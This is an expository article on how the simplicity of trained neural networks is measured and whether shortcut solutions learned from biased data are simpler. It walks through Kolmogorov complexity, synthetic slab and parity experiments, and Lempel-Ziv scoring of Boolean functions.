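# Measuring the simplicity of what a neural network has learned, and whether shortcut solutions are simpler

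## What it means to call one trained network simpler than another

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Many different settings usually achieve this, and two networks that give identical outputs on every training example can give opposite outputs on an input outside the training set. Here, a *solution* means a trained setting of the parameters that fits the training data, together with the input-output rule it computes.

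A common view in machine learning is that training tends to find simple solutions, and many researchers add that this is why networks so often learn rules their designers did not want. Both claims depend on a way to compare the simplicity of trained networks. There are several ways to do this, and they measure different properties.

### Shortcuts and biased data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its examples include networks that recognised cows as long as the cows stood on grass, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combining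 that with the hospital's pneumonia rate was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well. The *intended solution* uses the rule the designers wanted (here, a rule about cows or about lungs), and it keeps working when the grass or the token is no longer correlated with the label.

A shortcut works only when the training data are *biased*, which here means that an unintended feature predicts the label, so a rule using that feature fits as well as the intended rule or nearly as well. In *unbiased* data, the unintended feature is independent of the label and only the intended rule fits. Steinmann and colleagues (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024) trace such correlations either to the world or to the way people collect data. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a classifier can label many bird photographs correctly from the background alone. But if a photographer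 signed only the waterbird pictures, the signature would predict the label even though nothing in nature connects the two. Whether a feature is unintended depends on the task. For someone sorting the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the intended feature and the bird the unintended one.

Testing a network on held-back data does not expose a shortcut, because that data has the same bias as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures, and new ones of the same sort, by at least three rules, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When the researchers removed the link between shape and location, accuracy fell to the level of guessing,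 so the network had been following location. A test like this, on inputs where the competing rules give different answers, is called an *out-of-distribution test*.

### Four rules that fit the same training data

In a smaller case, we can list every rule. Suppose each input shows a digit, 0 or 1, in red or green. The designers want the network to report the digit, but in the training data every 0 is red and every 1 is green, so only two of the four combinations occur. Colour and digit are both *cues*, properties of the input that predict the label.

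A rule has to assign an answer, 0 or 1, to each of the four combinations, which allows sixteen rules in all. Training fixes two of the answers and leaves two open. Exactly four rules therefore fit:

| Rule | Red 0 (seen) | Green 1 (seen) | Red 1 (unseen) | Green 0 (unseen) | Accuracy on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: answer 1 if green | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Digit: answer 1 if the digit is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
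| AND: answer 1 if green and the digit is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| OR: answer 1 if green or the digit is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

The last column assumes that all four combinations are equally common and that the digit is the correct label. Identifying which rule a network follows requires testing it on both unseen combinations. A network that answers 0 to a red 1 may be following the colour rule or the AND rule, and only its answer to a green 0 can distinguish them. More training data of the same kind would not help, because all four rules fit any number of red 0s and green 1s.

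### Simpler in which language?

In the table, the colour rule and the digit rule are equally simple. Each copies one property of the input and ignores the other. Swapping the words "colour" and "digit" turns each rule into the other, so any score that treats the two properties alike must give both rules the same value. AND and OR use both properties and take a little longer to state.

Even that depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose that, instead of the colour and the digit, we record the colour and whether it matches the digit as it does in training (red with 0, green with 1). These two records still determine the digit, so no information is lost. The colour rule still copies one recorded property, but the digit rule now has to combine two, answering 1 for a green match or a red mismatch. If we instead record the digit and whether the colour matches it, the colour rule becomes the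 longer one.

Philosophers know this manoeuvre from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if it has been observed and is green, or has not been observed and is blue. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and the green hypothesis looks simpler to anyone whose vocabulary contains "green". But a speaker brought up on "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define green in terms of them. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the choice of basic words could therefore affect predictions based on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis.

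A real image classifier receives pixels rather than colour and digit as ready-made properties, and this makes colour simpler to compute than digit. The classifier can find the colour by adding up the red values and the green values over the whole image and comparing the totals. Every lit pixel carries the same information about colour, wherever it is and however the digit was written. Identifying the digit depends on how the pixels are arranged, which varies with handwriting. The gap is probably modest for telling 0 from 1, since checking whether the middle of the picture is lit would get many cases right, but it grows with harder distinctions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses coloured digits in a task of deciding whether the digit is smaller or greater than 5, and treats colour as the cue with the shorter encoding. Possible models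 of digit shape in that task range from ones that pick up crude geometric features to ones that capture the subtleties of handwriting.

So the colour rule is simpler relative to a language whose basic terms are pixel values. The network's design and earlier training are also part of that language. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the location shortcut in the stars and moons example, though the fully connected network learned it readily. Marty and colleagues note that a network that has already learned structure from varied data needs fewer additional bits to specify a complicated rule. For a network that could already read digits, the digit rule might be as simple as the colour rule.

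### Kolmogorov complexity and the constant

The best-known attempt to make simplicity independent of language is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. For a string x and a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any program,

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A million repetitions of "01" have a short program ("print 01 a million times"), while a patternless string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute K, the length of the shortest program, for every string. Finding that program requires knowing which shorter candidates ever stop running, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. Researchers therefore use approximations.

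The machine U plays the part of the language, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice matters. For any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in the language of U. Any program for V runs on U with this interpreter in front of it, so a string's shortest program on U is longer than its shortest program on V by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with the programming languages Lisp and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

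Learned rules are often too short for the constant c to be negligible. In the table above, a complete rule takes four bits, one answer per combination, while an interpreter for any practical language takes far more. The theorem guarantees that a ranking carries over to another language only when the gap between the two lengths is greater than 2c, since one length may rise by c while the other falls by c. For smaller gaps the order can flip. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to make a chosen string simple by changing the old language only so that one very short program replaces the string's long one.

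One reply is that a language built that way looks like cheating. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, propose assembly code, the low-level instructions of a processor, as a fairly unbiased reference language that in practice rules out tailor-made ones. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov supposed estimates from different "reasonable" languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A discrepancy of a few hundred bits matters little when comparing large files, but it could be as large as the entire difference in complexity between two rules about coloured digits.

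Another defence appeals to more data. Solomonoff prediction is a forecasting method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and versions of it based on different machines come to agree as observations accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that no computer can run the ideal versions, for which this is true, and that computable approximations do not always come to agree. The agreement also concerns only further observations from the same source. If a biased source produces only red 0s and green 1s, more data from it will not settle what to answer for a red 1.

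Sterkenburg (2026) goes further, arguing in *Solomonoff induction* that any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths and so has some simplicity bias. If he is right, the claim that networks prefer simple rules has little content without a specified measure of simplicity.

### What a measure can score

After fixing the language, one must still choose what to measure. Four different objects can be simple or complex, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

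| What one scores | In the coloured-digit example | A typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The cue or task | Colour against digit shape | How complicated a boundary separates the classes |
| The input-output function | The answers to a list of images | How far a compression program can shorten the list of answers |
| The trained parameters | The particular weights after training | How little the loss rises when the weights move (*flatness*) |
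| The course of learning | How training went | How many examples it takes to predict the labels well |

A cue can be scored without a trained network. One such score is *availability*, how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites findings by Hermann and colleagues that the features a model uses depend jointly on availability and *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the training labels. In the coloured-digit data, the cues are equally predictive, so any preference between them would have to come from availability or something else about the learner.

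A score for the function depends only on the network's outputs, not on its internals. Sterkenburg discusses such an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who drew the parameters of a fully connected network at random and recorded which Boolean function (a rule from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output) the network computed. The probability of a function f roughly followed 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in a string.

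Scoring a network's parameters differs from scoring its function, because many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, ReLU units pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output the same. The loss now reacts differently to small changes in the weights, however, so a flatness score can change even though any score for the function stays the same. The local learning coefficient is also a score for parameters. It measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good parameters shrinks as the allowed loss shrinks.

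Marty and colleagues estimate complexity from the course of learning, and they count a model as simple if a learner acquires it quickly, from few examples. Their measure depends on the learner as well as the rule learned, because a different architecture could acquire the same rule at a different speed.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks and their training to arrive at simple rules among those that fit the data. *When Data Imbalance Helps* uses the term for a reliance on the simplest available features, while Marty and colleagues use it for a tendency to find solutions that encode simple functions. Researchers also disagree about what causes the bias. According to the review in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the prevailing view attributes it to the architecture or the dynamics of gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, but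 other researchers found it in networks with random weights and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU.

Even if a network with random weights is more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one, it may still be unlikely to compute a simple function, because there are far more complex functions. For example, if there were about 2^k functions of complexity k, each with probability proportional to 2^(−k), every level of complexity would be equally likely.

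A preference for simple rules mostly helps on ordinary test data. Besides using the colour rule or the digit rule, a large network can fit its training images by memorising them one at a time, but that gives it no reliable way to classify new images. The preference steers training away from memorisation. But the colour rule also passes every ordinary test, because the test images are coloured the same way as the training images. If the preference also favours colour over shape, the harm appears only when colour no longer matches the digit as it did in training, and the network then gets every red 1 and every green 0 wrong. Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias a "double-edged sword", and they include cases where it protects against an unreliable cue because that cue is the more complicated one to use.

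They explain the trade-off through *two-part description length*. Suppose you want to send someone the labels for a set of images they already have. You can send a rule, followed by the extra information needed to recover any labels the rule leaves unexplained. The description length is the total number of bits. If colour agrees with the digit in nine images out of ten, the colour rule is short but needs more corrections as the number of images grows. A rule for reading digits is longer but doesn't need these corrections. The colour rule therefore gives the shorter message for few images, and the digit rule does for enough images. When the bias is perfect, as in the four-combination example, neither rule needs corrections, so the shorter rule gives the shorter message however many images there are. This argument describes an ideal compressor, and the hypothesis that trained networks behave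 like one needs to be tested by experiment.

Geirhos and colleagues made the stronger claim that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution. They added that what makes a solution easy depends on the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together. The claim is true by definition if "easy" just means whatever a network ends up learning, so testing it requires measuring ease or simplicity separately from the outcome. There are already reasons to expect exceptions. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which models learned a spurious correlation that was not inherently easier to learn. They also note that models can learn a shortcut because the relevant features are noisier, which makes the shortcut the better predictor on the training data but not necessarily the simpler one.

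## Synthetic data with simple and complex features that predict equally well

Researchers can measure simplicity separately from the outcome of training by building the data themselves and fixing each cue's complexity beforehand. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues did this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Other researchers had already credited simplicity bias with making networks generalise well, but had only vaguely defined "simple".

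### Slabs, digits and vehicles

In the synthetic datasets, each input is a list of numbers, each number is one feature, and there are two classes. On a *linear* feature, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other has values between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. On a *k-slab* feature, the values fall into k separate bands that alternate between the classes. Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, a 5-slab feature needs four because the class changes four times as the value increases, and a 7-slab feature needs six. This count, too, depends on how the inputs are recorded. For example, a 5-slab feature would become linear if the data gave only whether each value lies in an odd or an even band.

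One dataset combines a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and another combines a single five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab features. Each feature predicts the label perfectly by itself, so a network could use any one of them or all of them together. A random rotation of the data ensures that no feature corresponds to a single input coordinate.

Shah and colleagues also built an image version from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each picture in one class has a 0 above a car, and each picture in the other has a 1 above a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear feature and the photograph to the slabs, but only by analogy, since the slab definition applies to single numbers and not to blocks of pixels.

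### Randomising one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues test which feature a trained network uses by replacing one feature's value in every test example with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset, leaving the label and the other features unchanged. In the image version, they give each picture the digit from some other picture. The randomised feature no longer carries information about the label, so this is an out-of-distribution test.

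The researchers randomise the simple feature in one test and all the complex features together in another. If accuracy drops to 50%, the network depended on the randomised features. If accuracy and the network's raw outputs stay the same, the network did not use them. A network that averaged all 50 features would lose little accuracy when only the simple feature is randomised, because 49 predictive features would remain.

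Shah and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well the outputs rank one class above the other (0.5 for guessing, 1.0 for a perfect ranking). Randomising the simple feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5 on both datasets, while randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide fully connected network even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks also did not become less confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one.

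After the researchers deleted the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using the complex slab features, with the same number of examples. So neither network size nor a shortage of data can explain why the networks ignored the slabs before.

Four standard image networks behaved the same way on the joined pictures. They reached 100% accuracy using the digit, and randomising the photograph had essentially no effect on their outputs. This comparison is less clean than the slab experiment because the digit was a somewhat better predictor in practice as well as the simpler one. GoogLeNet, one of the four, got 95.4% when it had only the photographs.

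Another experiment separates the two explanations by making the simple feature the *worse* predictor. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that each allowed 100%. These are the results for three of the six fully connected networks they trained:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, complex features randomised | Test accuracy, simple feature randomised |
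|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 100 units | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 49.8% |
| 1 hidden layer, 200 units | 99.8% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 49.8% |
| 2 hidden layers, 300 units each | 99.8% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 49.8% |

The networks relied on the noisy linear feature and had about 5% error on new examples, although they could learn the slabs perfectly when the linear feature was absent. Their training accuracy was higher than the linear feature allows, so they must have fitted the remaining training examples in a way that did not generalize to the test data. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, though Shah and colleagues add that this does not rule out a variant of the training algorithm that would.

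They also proved a result for a simplified dataset with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and d − 2 noise features. After a constant number of training steps, a network with one hidden layer puts roughly √d times as much weight on the linear feature as on the slab feature. This happens even when the gap between the classes is much narrower on the linear feature, so a wider gap does not explain the larger weight.

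All this is strong evidence that a sufficiently simple feature can crowd out complex ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple features, but these results don't show it. In their images, the digit is a shortcut only because we choose to treat the vehicle as the intended cue.

### Dependence on a few directions of the input

The randomisation test requires knowing which part of the input holds which feature. In the joined pictures, one feature is in the top half and the other is in the bottom half, but an ordinary photograph has no such division between a bird and its background. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues proposed a definition that avoids this problem.

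Suppose an input x consists of d numbers. A projection matrix P of rank k keeps the part of x that lies in some k-dimensional subspace, and P⊥ keeps everything else, so that x = Px + P⊥x. A network f shows their form of simplicity bias if some P meets three conditions:

- k is much smaller than d.
- For any two examples x and x′, f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x). Replacing everything outside the subspace with material from another example barely changes the output.
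- A second network, trained only on P⊥x, reaches high accuracy.

Without the last condition, the definition would also cover a network that ignores most of its input because most of it is useless.

Morwani and colleagues proved that such a bias arises for a broad family of datasets whose features are independent given the label. In these datasets, one feature is linearly separable with a wide enough gap, and none of the others is, but the others are still enough to classify the data perfectly. A network with one hidden layer learns to depend only on the linear feature, however many others there are. The slab datasets are special cases of this family. The proof applies to networks of infinite width and assumes that training converges and that several technical conditions hold.

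To measure the bias on trained networks, the researchers used ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on those numbers, then found P by a method that depended on the starting weights. With one kind of starting weights, the first-layer weight matrix had nearly low rank by the end of training, so they took P from the few directions in which the matrix was strongest. With the other kind, the rank stayed high, so they held the trained network fixed and searched for a subspace on which its predictions were correct, and outside of which they were uninformative.

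With P in hand, they could mix pairs of examples as in the second condition and record the accuracy. The results for the first kind of start were:

| Dataset | Rank of P | Accuracy | After randomising everything outside P | After randomising P | Second network, trained without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 2 classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
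| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| Digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |

Imagenette is a set of easy ImageNet classes, and Waterbirds shows water and land birds mostly on matching backgrounds. Landbirds are the larger class in Waterbirds, so always guessing "landbird" is right more than 50% of the time. In every row, a few of the 2,048 directions largely determine the predicted class, and the discarded directions hold enough information to train another good classifier. The match is looser than the sign ≈ suggests, because randomising everything outside P changed the raw outputs by 25% to 39% of their size, though the predicted class usually stayed the same.

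The rank of P, unlike the number of linear pieces, is a property of a trained network, but it does not identify a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the procedure does not show whether the three directions describe the bird, the background or a mixture. Even a single direction can combine cues, as when a linear classifier adds a score for colour to a score for shape. The rank also counts directions in ResNet-50's output, and one such direction may be a complicated function of the pixels.

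Morwani and colleagues compared the complexity of the two networks by measuring how often a straight boundary reproduced each one's decisions. On Waterbirds, the straight boundary matched 97.3% of the first network's decisions and 93.2% of the second's, so the directions the first network used allowed a simpler boundary. On two-class Imagenette, the difference was under one percentage point.

### Boolean functions of chosen degree

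Most real shortcuts have exceptions, such as the occasional waterbird on land. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varies the unintended feature's reliability as well as its complexity. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The intended or "core" feature is a function of one group of positions and always gives the correct label. The unintended or "spurious" feature is a function of a separate group and gives the wrong label for a share q of the training examples. The remaining positions are noise.

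The features come from two families of functions. A *parity* of degree d multiplies d inputs together, so flipping any one of them flips the answer. A *staircase* of degree d adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to a product of d inputs, and outputs the sign of the total. Both kinds get harder to learn as the degree rises. The time needed grows exponentially with the degree for parities but only polynomially for staircases, because learning the short products helps a network find the long ones. Degree can therefore be used to compare the difficulty of functions within a family, but not between the two families.

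Qiu and colleagues measure a function's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. Under that definition, concluding that networks learn simple features first would be almost circular. Their main finding avoids this problem because it concerns how an unintended feature affects the learning of the intended one. They trained two-layer networks on a continuous supply of fresh examples and counted the epochs until a network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the intended feature on balanced data. A simpler unintended feature delayed this point, and so did a more reliable one. Even an unintended feature almost as complex as the intended one caused a delay. Reliability made little difference up to a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply.

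Part of the explanation is a short calculation. With the usual loss, the pull that an example exerts on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. An untrained network assigns 1/2. Once a network has learned the unintended feature as well as possible, it assigns probability q to the wrong label on ordinary examples, which make up a share 1 − q of the data, and probability 1 − q on the exceptions, which make up a share q. The average pull is

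(1 − q)·q + q·(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q),

which is 4q(1 − q) times its original value of 1/2. With q = 0.1, the pull towards the intended feature falls to 36% of what it would be without the unintended one. With q = 0.01 it falls to about 4%. The calculation assumes that the part of the network that has not learned the unintended feature still outputs roughly zero.

The simpler feature also has an advantage at the start of training. For parities of degree s (unintended) and c (intended) on inputs of length n, the initial gradient picks out the unintended feature's positions more strongly by a factor of order (1 − 2q)·n^((c−s)/2). With s = 4 and c = 10, two values used in the experiments, the factor grows as n³.

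Even with q = 0.01, the networks in these experiments eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. In the noisy slab data, the linear feature failed on 5% of examples, yet the networks never used the slabs. A plausible reason is that Shah and colleagues trained on a fixed set of examples, so their networks could fit the exceptions individually, leaving little error to push them towards the slabs. Networks trained on fresh examples cannot reduce their error this way.

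The networks still kept the unintended feature after learning the intended one. The hidden units split into two groups, one for each feature, and when q was small, the unintended feature remained easy to read from the network long after its answers had become correct. With staircases, the networks learned both features at the same time. This undermines methods that stop training early and treat the network's mistakes as the exceptions to the shortcut, because they rely on the network learning the shortcut first.

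### A proof for a linear feature and an XOR label

Qiu and colleagues analysed stages of training separately and assumed suitable conditions at the start of each. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) instead follows training from its random start. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates a network using small random batches of examples.

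Each input is a string of d values, each either +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the XOR of the first two values, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third value, x₃, equals the label except on a share q of examples, and all other values are random. A network can therefore classify nearly every example correctly by copying x₃, or all of them by combining x₁ and x₂.

The theorem applies under these assumptions:

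- The network has two layers with ReLU units. SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with fresh examples in every batch.
- The width is much larger than log⁵(d) and much smaller than some fixed power of d. The learning rate η is well below 1/log³(d), and the scale θ of the starting weights is smaller than a high power of 1/log(d). Neither η nor θ may be smaller than an inverse power of d.
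- The batch size is much larger than d·log⁶(d)/θ².
- The share of exceptions q is much smaller than 1/log(d).

After on the order of log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer with larger starting weights, the network classifies almost all ordinary examples correctly and almost all exceptions incorrectly. The fraction of each group that doesn't fit this pattern, and the probability that the result fails, are at most d^(−C) for a large constant C.

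Glasgow had shown that the same kind of network can learn XOR from about d examples, times a power of log(d), when x₃ carries no information. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that with starting weights of order one over a power of log(d), x₃ still dominates after that many examples, up to factors of log log(d). An amount of data that would have been enough to learn XOR is therefore no longer enough once the easier feature is present. For much smaller starting weights, their result matches Glasgow's number of steps but needs far larger batches. The network then sees more data than in Glasgow's result and still fails to learn XOR, though LaBonte and Muthukumar think the small starting weights slow the learning of XOR further.

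According to the proof, this happens because x₃ is correlated with the label by itself, while x₁ and x₂ are each uncorrelated with it and useful only in combination. Early in training, the weights for both features grow by a similar factor at every step, but each step also adds a constant amount that is about √d times larger for x₃. The network soon becomes confident on ordinary examples, so they change the weights very little, and the growth of the XOR weights slows exponentially.

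The condition on q is restrictive because the share of exceptions must shrink toward zero as inputs get longer. With natural logarithms, 1/log(d) is about 0.22 for d = 100 and 0.07 for d = 1,000,000, and q has to be well below that. The result remains unproved for a constant share of exceptions. In simulations with d = 100 and larger values of q, some units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the networks eventually classified both ordinary examples and exceptions correctly while keeping units devoted to x₃. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which XOR overtakes x₃ only for an idealised single unit, not for the full network. The theorem also describes the network at only one point in training, so it does not rule out that the network learns XOR later.

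### Complexity that the designer supplies

These experiments isolate cause and effect unusually well because a researcher can change the complexity of one feature, keep everything else fixed, and see how the trained network changes. Deleting the simple feature then shows whether the network could have learned the complex one. Researchers can do neither with natural photographs, because changing how complicated a background is also changes much else.

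Experimenters have this control because they know the features in advance. Without a list of the features a trained network might use, they cannot count linear pieces or look up a degree. The rank of P comes closest to a score for such a network, but Morwani and colleagues measured it on small networks on top of fixed ResNet-50 features. Other scores, such as how far a network's list of answers can be compressed, don't require knowing the features.

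The designers' notions of complexity also differ from description length. A program that multiplies the values at ten specified positions is only slightly longer than one that does so for four, yet training time grows exponentially with the degree. Copying x₃ and multiplying x₁ by x₂ both take very short programs. In these cases, the networks are limited by how hard it is for gradient descent to find the rule, which can be hard even when the rule is short.

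Finally, the designer of a synthetic dataset decides which feature counts as unintended, and in nearly all this work it is the simple one. Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks for shortcut learning also have unintended features that are much simpler than the intended ones. On such data, a preference for simple features will look like a preference for shortcuts, but some shortcuts in natural images are not simple.

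## Compressing a network's outputs, tested on coloured digits

To compute a compression score, a researcher runs the network on a fixed list of inputs, records the sequence of outputs, and measures how much a compression program can shorten it. The method works best on networks with a few yes-or-no inputs, because the list can then include every possible input.

### From a list of answers to a score

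A network with n Boolean inputs can receive 2^n combinations of input values. With four inputs, we can list the 16 combinations in numerical order (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111) and write down the network's output for each. The resulting string of 16 bits completely describes the network's function. There are 2^(2^n) possible functions of n inputs, which is 65,536 for four inputs and about 3 × 10^38 for seven.

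*Lempel-Ziv complexity* counts the distinct patterns that a program meets while reading the string. The program reads from left to right and cuts the string into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from every stretch that began earlier. The last word may be a repeat, because the string runs out. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use a version that reads the string in both directions. If x has L bits and N(x) is its number of words, the score is

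K̃(x) = log₂(L) · [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2,

except that a string of only 0s or only 1s gets log₂(L).

Consider the rule that copies the fourth input, which gives 0101010101010101. The words are 0, then 1, then the remaining fourteen bits, which only continue a pattern that began at the first bit. Reading backwards also gives three words, so the score is 4 × 3 = 12. The irregular string 0001101001000101 splits into 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. It has six words in each direction and scores 24. The same counting gives these scores for some other rules:

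| Rule | Answers, in numerical order of the inputs | Words in each direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 0000000000000000 | – | 4 |
| Copy the fourth input | 0101010101010101 | 3 | 12 |
| Copy the first input | 0000000011111111 | 3 | 12 |
| Copy the second input | 0000111100001111 | 4 | 16 |
| No evident rule | 0001101001000101 | 6 | 24 |
| Parity: answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd | 0110100110010110 | 7 | 28 |

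Parity gets the highest score in the table, although it takes only one line to state. The program looks for repeated stretches, and parity produces few of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that a string can reach the maximum score without being random, so a function with a high score may still have a short description.

The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Copying the second bit of the input is no more complicated than copying the first, yet it scores 16 instead of 12. If we listed all the inputs with an even number of 1s first, the parity string would become 0000000011111111 and its score would fall from 28 to 12. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the order is not a property of the function, but they say its effect is negligible when the order is simple, as numerical order is. The order is part of the language we choose for measuring simplicity.

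### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues wanted to know which functions a network computes when its parameters are random. They started from a result by Dingle, Camargo and Louis about a broad class of procedures that turn inputs into outputs. Applied to a neural network, it limits the probability P(f) that random parameters compute the function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

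The constants a and b depend on the network's design and on the complexity measure, but not on f. If a = 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the ceiling, so the ceiling for the irregular string above is 2^12, or 4,096, times lower than that for copying the fourth input.

The result requires that the procedure has a short description, that many parameter settings lead to the same function, and that the procedure is nonlinear and does not mostly produce pseudorandom output. Neural networks plausibly meet these conditions. But the bound is only an upper limit on how common a function can be, so it rules out functions that are both complex and common but allows a simple function to be rare. It also doesn't prove that networks favour some functions over others, only that any such bias must stay within the limit.

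To measure the bias, the researchers used a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. They drew up to 10^10 random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The frequencies closely followed a curve in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r·ln 2^128). On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, whereas choosing uniformly among all the functions would give each one a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39). Most of the curve is extrapolation, because 10^10 draws are too few to measure how rare the rarest functions are.

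The result also held for measures other than Lempel-Ziv complexity. Frequent functions tended to have short Boolean expressions and answers that rarely changed when one or two inputs were flipped. These measures correlated with each other, but sometimes a function was regular by one measure and not by another.

### Likelier functions and simpler outcomes

Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, complex functions may be more likely in total, because the number of functions grows so fast with complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the preference for simple functions exactly cancels this growth.

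Their evidence comes from weakening the preference. The preprint of that work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), again uses networks with seven Boolean inputs, but with ten layers of 40 units and tanh, an S-shaped activation function, in place of ReLU. The researchers drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its width σ from 1 to 8. Wider curves weaken the preference in tanh networks but barely affect it in ReLU networks.

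With σ = 1, random networks computed functions at every level of complexity about equally often, as such a cancellation would produce. With σ = 8, they computed mostly complex functions. Even then, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this advantage was too small to make a simple outcome likely.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, stopping when all 64 answers were correct, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training answers, and choosing among them at random would do no better than guessing on the test inputs. The σ = 1 networks did much better than the σ = 8 networks when the target function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. Over 1,000 random starts, the function the σ = 1 networks found most often was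 usually simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually found more complex functions than the target.

Mingard and colleagues scored the functions that the networks had learned, so their result is direct evidence about trained solutions. It also shows that a network can fit its training data with a rule simpler than the intended one. However, the 64 missing inputs were not chosen to make an unintended cue predictive, so the data did not have the kind of bias that produces shortcuts.

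They also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. If P(K) is the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, the prediction for m training examples is

P(K after training) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m,

where ε(K) is the error rate of the most accurate functions of that complexity. The first factor depends only on the network and its random parameters, and the second only on the data. The prediction matched the main pattern in the trained networks for several targets and training-set sizes. This supports the idea that training picks functions roughly in proportion to how often random parameters compute them, among those that fit.

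When training data are biased so that a shortcut and the intended rule both fit every example, the data do not favour either one, and the choice depends on how often random parameters compute each. The bound can then help explain why a network learns one cue rather than the other, but upper bounds on two probabilities do not determine which is larger. Researchers would also need evidence that both probabilities are close to their bounds.

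### Activation functions and the scale of the weights

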